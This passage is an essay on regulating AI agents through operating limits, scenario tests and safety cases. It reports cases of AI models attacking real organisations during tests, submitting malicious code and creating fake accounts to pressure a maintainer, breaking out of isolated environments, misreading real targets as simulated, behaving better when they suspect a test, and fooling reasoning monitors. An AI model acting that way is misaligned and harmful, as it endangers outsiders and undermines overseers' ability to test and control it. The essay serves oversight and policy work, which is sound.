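| Number of agents | At most 20 copies at once | EU cap on registrations |

Software can check many of these limits exactly. A car may misjudge fog, but a payment system can always check whether a payment exceeds $100. A list of permitted tools is less useful if one of them allows a very wide range of actions. IMDA points out that an agent that controls a computer and its browser can do anything a person could do with them.

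For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to bad weather is untrusted text, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Untrusted text is worse in one respect, because an attacker can design it to get past the agent's defences. When Google and Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer, malicious instructions in a chatbot's replies sometimes led an agent to open arbitrary web addresses.

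### From the Trail of Bits proposal to limits in software

The idea of giving AI systems in general an ODD goes back to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf argued that a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risk without defined operating conditions. She wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than "generic" vehicles.

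Assessors would describe each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards that arise when these factors combine. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin may miss cancers in patients with darker skin. Assessors would rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard, and the measures they chose to address it would become safety requirements.

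These headings help find hazards, but they don't stop a system from leaving its domain. Khlaaf wrote them before agents were common, and they don't cover how long a system may run or whether anyone can undo its actions.

Later proposals get closer to limits that software can enforce. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about authorisation and privacy to the usual physical conditions of an operational design domain. Software checks whether the agent is inside its domain, then sets its level of autonomy, its permitted tools and the longest it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot must visit three rooms. If one closes for a clinical procedure, the software cancels that visit, and if a corridor is dim, it lowers the robot's speed. Outside its domain, the agent must do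 less, hand over to a person or enter a minimal risk condition, as a self-driving car would.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose an "Agent Operating Envelope" for office software. It covers nearly everything in the table above, along with whom the agent may deal with and when the company must withdraw the agent's permission. Railway engineers have also adopted the ODD, through a 2025 German specification, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every use of AI would benefit from one. Most of this work has yet to be put into practice. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate their method with a fictional bank and acknowledge that trials are needed to show whether it improves decisions.

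### A specimen set of limits

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle about 100 refund requests a day. Its limits might look like this.

| Limit | What enforces it | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the orders of the customer who has logged in | Order database | The database refuses access |
| Refunds only the card used for the purchase, and no more than the price | Payment system | The payment fails |
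| Refunds at most $100 per order on its own | Payment system | A member of staff decides |
| Refunds at most $3,000 a day, counting all copies of the agent | Payment system | All copies stop paying |
| Waits 24 hours before the money leaves | Payment system | Staff can cancel |
| Works on one request for at most 30 minutes | Software that runs the agent | Staff take over |
| Refunds only goods that were faulty or late | Instruction | Nothing, unless someone checks |
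| Discusses only the shop's orders | Instruction | Nothing, unless someone checks |
| Passes distressed customers to a person | Instruction | Nothing, unless someone checks |

The $100 limit applies to each order because the agent could otherwise split a $300 refund into three payments. The daily limit covers all copies together because 20 copies with separate limits could pay out $60,000 a day. If nobody looked at the refunds for a week, the shop could lose at most $21,000. The shop can calculate this without estimating the agent's failure rate, but the limits don't make the agent accurate, and it could make bad refunds every day without exceeding them.

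The last three limits need judgement. A database can't tell whether a kettle arrived broken, so the shop has to rely on the agent to follow its instructions. IMDA advises companies to prefer limits the system enforces, especially for risky actions, because an agent may "forget" an instruction or an attacker may get round it. The shop could instead have the payment system wait until the warehouse scans the returned kettle. That would be a firmer limit, but customers would have to post back goods worth less than the postage.

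Some companies already limit what their agents can do, according to IMDA's case studies. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer before each monthly run of the payroll agent, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. The software company Dayos sorts requests to its IT department by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests on its own and needs an engineer's approval for 30%. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rate.

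### What each limit costs

A general-purpose agent has no stated use, and people want it because it can do many kinds of tasks. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent with both wide powers and high independence as the "theoretical high-value target". By that reasoning, each limit removes some of what the customer is paying for. In *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, Olson (2025) reports that some companies have replaced open-ended chatbots with narrower products because they feared liability, and may be giving up some of the technology's appeal.

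*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) advises teams to use an agent only if the task is open-ended and they can specify in advance how to contain the harm. But the more open-ended a task is, the harder it is to foresee what the agent will need to do, and so to write limits that still let it do the task.

Some limits reduce an agent's usefulness more than others. If 90 of the shop's 100 daily requests are for less than $100, and staff need five minutes for each of the others, the $100 limit leaves staff with 50 minutes of work a day. Without the agent, they would spend more than eight hours. A personal assistant would lose more from a limit on combining tools, because much of its value comes from using them together. To pay a bill that arrives by email, it needs access to both the inbox and the bank account, but with that access, an instruction hidden in an email could make it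 misuse the account. For an agent with 20 tools, assessing every pair would mean 190 assessments.

Limits on irreversible steps often reduce an agent's usefulness less than limits on tools do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives examples such as drafting a message without sending it, or reserving a fare without buying the ticket. The agent does most of the work and a person does the last step. This protection weakens if the person approves 50 drafts a day and stops reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections may mean they are approving actions without checking them.

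A limit can also restrict an agent's effects without naming a use, contrary to what the objection assumes. SORA's ground risk classes for drones, for example, don't depend on whether a drone is filming a wedding or delivering medicine. An assistant could likewise take on any task as long as it spends no more than $50 a day and sends nothing without approval. Limits on effects preserve much of the range of tasks an agent can do, so they seem the best answer to the objection. They don't help when the harm comes from the agent's advice, because an agent that is only allowed to read documents could still rank job applicants unfairly.

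### Approving the deployment instead of the model

Where the use matters, approval can apply to each deployment. Cuneo and colleagues take this approach because tests of the model alone can't justify a deployment. In their example, a fictional bank lets an assistant prepare payments, and the client approves each one. Adding a new source of bills would require new tests, and letting the assistant trade shares would require a separate decision. The bank could reuse earlier evidence that still applied, but it couldn't rely on the earlier permission.

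However, users might not keep to the approved purpose. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that in March 2026 developers found that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering bot, would also write computer code. One developer connected it to a coding program and invited others to do the same with other companies' bots. Chipotle's terms of use restricted changes to the service, but it took a change to the software to end the practice.

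A customer might get the shop's refund agent to write code despite the limit on its topics. The shop would pay for some computing, but the limits on the agent's effects would still prevent a refund above the price of an order.

It is harder to stop an employer from using a general office agent to sort job applications, because the agent needs the same tools to sort invoices. Unlike a surgeon who uses a robot off-label, an office manager who uses an agent this way may have no relevant training. The EU's AI Act relies on the purpose the provider intends, but DLA Piper (2026) sets out an argument that users define the purpose of a multi-purpose system, since they choose what to do with it. That argument is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording.

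The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are stricter. According to a passage quoted in Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. An office agent could therefore be high-risk before anyone had used it for hiring. The law firm Freshfields adds that excluding high-risk uses only in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the provider's sales and technical documents must also describe the intended use.

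The draft would give providers a good reason to state what their agents are for. But even if a provider excluded hiring in every document, a customer could still upload 200 CVs and use the agent for hiring. A regulator could require software that detects and blocks the most sensitive uses, although the software would sometimes block a user who only wanted help with their own CV.

### What happened when a limit existed only in words

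In 2026 Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody had specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. The limit on where they could operate therefore existed only as a false statement in their instructions.

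Anthropic's view of the incidents changed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, called the first three closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After further experiments, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, concluded that the models had also been reckless and had dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet. The three models behaved differently:

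- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. In most reruns it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't. In reruns, it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

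Clear instructions would therefore have helped, but not reliably. In a later simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A limit that relies on the agent to judge where it is can fail, just as a weather limit can fail if a car doesn't recognise fog.

Other limits might have reduced the harm. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a required hourly check by a person would have given many chances to notice the problem. Anthropic also found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A direct check of the network connection would not have depended on that reasoning.

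In these incidents, Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something and had switched off its usual safeguards, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore only weak evidence of how often a refund agent would exceed its limits, but they strongly suggest that instructions alone cannot be relied on to keep an agent within them.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. That is probably right, but isolation can fail too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there. People who set limits for an agent that is good at breaking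 into computers have to plan for it to look for ways around them, a problem engineers don't face when they design a car's limits.

### What lies outside the boundary

SORA requires drone operators to consider the adjacent area, where a drone might crash if it flew away. For Anthropic's test environments, the adjacent area was the whole internet, even though the environments contained only fictional companies and so seemed to pose little risk. In one incident the model's actions affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that it had not set out to attack.

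The drone layers fit the refund agent fairly well. Routine refunds are the flight geography, and requests that need approval are the contingency volume, where staff can still put things right. The 24-hour wait is the buffer. The adjacent area is everything the agent could reach if the payment system's checks failed. It is small if the agent's password works only for refunds, and very large if the shop has given the agent the same password as its finance director. A regulator could ask every company what its agent could reach in that case and who would notice. Who would notice matters because, when Anthropic tried to contact the organisations its models had entered, the two it got through to had not detected anything.

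Two parts of the drone rule don't carry over to AI agents. SORA bases the size of the adjacent area on how far a drone could fly, but an agent on the internet can reach a server in another country as easily as one nearby. SORA also requires less containment for more reliable drones. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes in its work but also be better at getting past its limits, so a regulator shouldn't relax containment just because the agent has a good record.

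According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default allows agents built into other companies' software to act only within that software. Anything more needs MSD's approval. This is less convenient, but it limits the other systems an agent could affect while tests of agents that work across several systems are still immature.

### Weighing benefits for each use

Once a company has stated an agent's use and limits, something like the FDA's benefit-risk determination becomes possible. Cuneo and colleagues would have their bank compare the assistant with ordinary online banking and human staff. The assistant would have to resolve requests at least as well, with less effort for clients and no increase in the cost per resolved request, including the cost of failures. They add that a less independent agent may be the better choice if it provides the same benefit.

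The weighing can also apply to a single limit. Suppose the shop considers raising the refund agent's limit from $100 to $500 per order. The agent would then handle eight more requests a day, averaging $250 each, and save $32 of staff time at $4 per request. If 1% of these refunds were wrong, they would cost $20 a day, leaving a daily gain of $12. But the shop would also have to raise the daily limit from $3,000 to about $5,000. If the agent wrongly paid out the extra $2,000 on just one day, the loss would cancel more than five months of gains. The shop would probably do better to keep the lower limit.

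This sum includes only the shop's money. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer loses $250 and the shop keeps it, and none of the spending limits prevents that. The FDA weighs benefits and risks to the same patient, whereas a company often gets the benefit of an agent while customers or strangers bear the risk. Letting the company judge whether the risk is tolerable, as IMDA does, is reasonable for an agent that books meeting rooms, but much less reasonable for one that screens job applicants or handles benefit claims.

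A regulator could not review every deployment, but it could copy SORA's mix of declarations and outside verification. MSD does something similar internally, with a quick process for agents that have few powers and a review of the technical design for the most powerful. A regulator could publish standard limits for common uses, accept a declaration from any company that keeps within them, and weigh the benefits itself only when a company wants to exceed them. Companies could then begin with small tasks. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, joint guidance from CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, and agencies in four other countries also advises this. The regulator would still need to inspect some declared deployments, since a company might declare a $100 limit that exists only in the agent's instructions.

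## Whether scenario tests and safety cases could show that an AI agent is safe enough

Operating limits cap the damage an agent can do, but a regulator may also want to know how the agent behaves within them. For cars, scenario tests provide much of the answer, and a safety case explains why the results are good enough. Scenario tests are informative only if three assumptions hold:

1. Testers can list the situations that matter.
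2. The tests closely resemble those situations.
3. The machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

All three are harder to defend for a general-purpose agent than for a car, and the third is the most doubtful.

### Listing the situations

The EU describes road scenarios with measurable quantities such as speeds and gaps, so an inspector can see which combinations nobody has tested. Tests of AI agents are less systematic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes a large test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An automated process generated its 100 scenarios. In each, the agent works on a cybersecurity exercise with a stated target and starts from a summary of earlier failed attempts. The test measures whether the agent then attacks outsiders by inserting malicious code into software they maintain (a supply-chain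 attack). Another AI model simulates the outside world, so no real person is at risk.

AISI tested eight models from Anthropic (Claude Mythos and Opus) and OpenAI (GPT).

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
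| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

AISI also recorded how far each run went. The stages ranged from investigating an outsider, through steps such as creating a fake identity, to delivering the code. A regulator would have to decide which stage counts as a failure. All eight models often investigated outsiders, which does no harm in itself.

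Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they gave different reasons for stopping short of an attack. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have attacked. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, respectively.

A scenario test measures how often an agent fails in a given situation, but not how often it will meet that situation. If an agent makes no attacks in 300 runs, the rule of three implies that its true attack rate in that situation is probably below 1%. If one real task in 100,000 puts the agent in that situation, it will probably attack there in fewer than one task in ten million. Companies could estimate how often such situations occur from their task logs, much as carmakers use traffic recordings. They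 would have to search for all tasks in which the agent could have done harm, including those where it did none.

All 100 scenarios also concern one kind of misconduct in one kind of work, and Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they have no evidence about other settings. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents*, a forum post, proposes a way to find such gaps. Testers would derive a finite map of categories from the agent's specification, run random scenarios in each, retrain the agent where it does badly, and retest it on new scenarios.

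This would work well for an agent with one job. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles eight kinds of request, five kinds of customer behaviour, four states of an order and three kinds of software fault. That makes 480 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 144,000 runs, which 100 copies of the agent could finish in a day at a minute per run. A general-purpose agent has no specification to derive such a map from, and each new tool adds categories. By the post's own account, the method also doesn't deal with a model that tries to defeat it.

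### Making the test realistic

Much of an agent's surroundings is software, which testers can copy more accurately than they can simulate a wet road. The shop could test its agent on an exact copy of its order database. The rest of the internet and the people on it are much harder to simulate, as GPT-6 Astra's results show.

Carmakers check a simulator by running the same scenarios in it and on a track. Anthropic has developed a rough equivalent, the "realism win rate", which measures how easily one can tell simulated test transcripts from real ones. Its researchers used the measure to find out whether giving the simulator resources from real deployments makes the tests more convincing.

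An agent that recognises a simulation may behave worse than it would in real use, because it has less reason to hold back when nobody is real. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may therefore be too high. Even so, its attacks went beyond its assigned task, and models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Anthropic's did when they attacked real organisations in 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model states that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that attacks whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will do harm the first time it mistakes a real setting for one.

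### Agents that recognise a test

The opposite bias arises when an agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has affected the results of some behavioural tests.

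Models have since become more likely to recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, concludes that unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future versions always know when they are in a test. That is a prudent assumption for anyone designing tests, though an increase from one model to the next doesn't prove it.

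Suppose, using invented figures, that a model attacks in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in real situations where it does not suspect a test. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but they may miss some cases. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. When AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted the suspicion.

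Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but showed much more awareness of the test, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A regulator deciding whether to approve one of these models would face the same question.

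### The replay of the July 2026 attack

AISI built these scenarios after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

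Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. AISI replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code, to find out whether better information would have stopped it. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their progress because their memory is limited. AISI added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. It then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated results. Separately, AISI asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone and whether the attack was within the exercise.

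After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it went on to attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because it suspected a test. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether an attack would harm real people, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

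An agent's answers about right and wrong are therefore poor evidence of what it will do. Learner drivers in Britain must pass a practical test as well as a theory test, and a regulator should likewise watch an agent work instead of only questioning it.

The models' explanations of their actions were unreliable too. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid justification AISI found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that it comes from training that rewards completing tasks, but has only indirect evidence.

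### Volkswagen and the on-road test

Carmakers have also sold cars that could detect a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the laboratory emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference when they drove cars on public roads with portable instruments.

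European regulators responded by adding an on-road test to the laboratory one, and made the on-road test compulsory for new car models in 2017. At first they let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later lowered this to about 1.4 times. The on-road test is hard to cheat because it closely resembles ordinary driving.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, so a ban on such software and a large fine could deter other companies from doing the same. As far as anyone knows, no developer programs its AI models to recognise tests, but models seem to learn to do so in training. A ban would therefore not be enough, which would make it more useful to test agents in real use, as regulators test cars' emissions on the road.

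The closest equivalent so far is "deployment simulation", in which OpenAI has a new model respond to past conversations before release and checks its replies for misconduct. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations and tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. The method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a behaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that models suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests.

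This is a real advance on invented scenarios, but it has several limits:

- **Rare failures.** Even if a single model had replied in all 1.3 million conversations without a failure, the rule of three would support only a failure rate below about one in 430,000.
- **Long tasks.** Once a new agent acts differently from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to its coding agent, Codex, where this is a bigger problem than in chat.
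- **New uses.** Past conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.
- **Access.** Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations.

A regulator could avoid the last problem by acting as a customer. For example, inspectors could order kettles from the shop through ordinary accounts, make both honest and false refund claims, and see which ones the agent pays. The agent would have little evidence that it was being tested, because the orders and payments would be real. Inspectors could also allow a limited gap between the results of these checks and the official tests, as the emissions rules do, and investigate any company whose agent fails more than, say, twice as often in the checks.

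Inspectors can't test the most serious dangers this way. An on-road emissions test does no more harm than an ordinary drive, but a realistic test of whether an agent attacks strangers may end with the agent attacking a stranger. AISI's July test used the open internet, which made it realistic but also endangered outsiders.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

No test result is therefore enough by itself, and someone has to argue that the evidence as a whole shows the agent is safe enough. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as did *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, and that AISI has drafted outlines of safety cases for particular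 dangers.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four main arguments.

| Argument | Claim | Typical evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause the harm even if it tried | Tests of dangerous abilities | More capable models |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Exercises in which testers try to defeat the safeguards | Models that can get round safeguards |
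| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but won't | Tests of conduct, research on how the model works | Models that recognise tests |
| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe | The adviser's record | Errors the adviser shares with the system |

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on inability, in which a model poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the model falls short of certain dangerous abilities, with a margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use it. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch is only an illustration, but it shows how far the evidence is from the target. A test may show that a model can't design a weapon, but it doesn't yield a probability anywhere near as precise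 as one in ten million.

Inability is the simplest of the four to test and the first to fail as models improve. OpenAI has already classed both GPT-6.2 models as meeting its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it can hardly argue that they are incapable of a serious attack. GPT-5.5's score of zero in AISI's scenarios has the same weakness, because it seems to result more from obstacles than from the model's restraint.

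The developer of a more capable model has to argue that safeguards will work or that the model can be trusted. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are a common safeguard, but they become less reliable as models get better at hiding their reasoning or working without it. The argument that a model can be trusted depends on tests of its behavior, which assume that it behaves the same when nobody is testing it. If the developer defers to an adviser's judgment instead, somebody still has to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

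Control arguments are strongest when the safeguard doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If a shop's payment system blocks any refund above $100, the shop can argue that its agent can't issue a larger one, however capable it is, as long as it can't tamper with the payment system. This is also partly an inability argument, but it is about the agent's access rather than its skill. A developer can't make this argument about a model with open internet access.

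### Whether to require them now

The UN driving rules are the best precedent for requiring safety cases for AI agents now. They require safety cases because tests are incomplete and software changes constantly, and both reasons apply at least as strongly to agents. Regulators adopted the rules without waiting for an agreed way to measure a careful driver. An AI regulator that waited for perfect tests might wait many years while companies released agents anyway.

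Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case exposes its assumptions and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a developer claims that its agent won't attack outsiders and cites 300 simulated runs without an attack. A reviewer could object that the agent suspected a test in most of them. If the developer can't answer the objection, the claim fails, and the developer must find better evidence or restrict what the agent can reach.

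Vehicle authorities don't rely on safety cases alone. They also have crash data to check a safety case against, and they can refuse approval, whereas none of the main rules for AI agents requires official approval before release.

Safety engineers have long worried that safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that writing safety cases for AI would harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The worry is plausible, because a team that has to argue for safety has a reason to look only for evidence that supports its case. A polished document could also persuade a board or a minister that an unsolved problem has been solved. This happened with the safety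 case for the Nimrod, an aircraft, and aircraft are far better understood than AI agents.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think safety cases can help but that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In safety-critical industries, work on a safety case begins during design and continues until the system is retired. In most AI versions, the argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this to declaring an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in testing, when much of the confidence should come from decisions made while building it. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses the document merely to approve what it already meant to do.

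This criticism is largely right, but AI developers can't just copy aircraft engineers, who know far more about how each part affects the whole. Developers can at least document how they trained a model, because a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere if it was trained on situations much like those in the test. OpenAI updated its report on GPT-6 Astra six days after publication to explain which tests it had built after training. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

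How much a regulator should rely on a safety case depends on the agent. For the refund agent, the shop can test nearly all the relevant combinations, inspectors can check the results by posing as customers, and the payment system limits the damage if both miss a problem. A safety case could reasonably support approval of that agent. For a general-purpose agent with open access to the internet, a regulator could still require a safety case, mainly to make the developer disclose which claims it can't support. But the regulator should not treat it as proof of safety until testers can show that the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.
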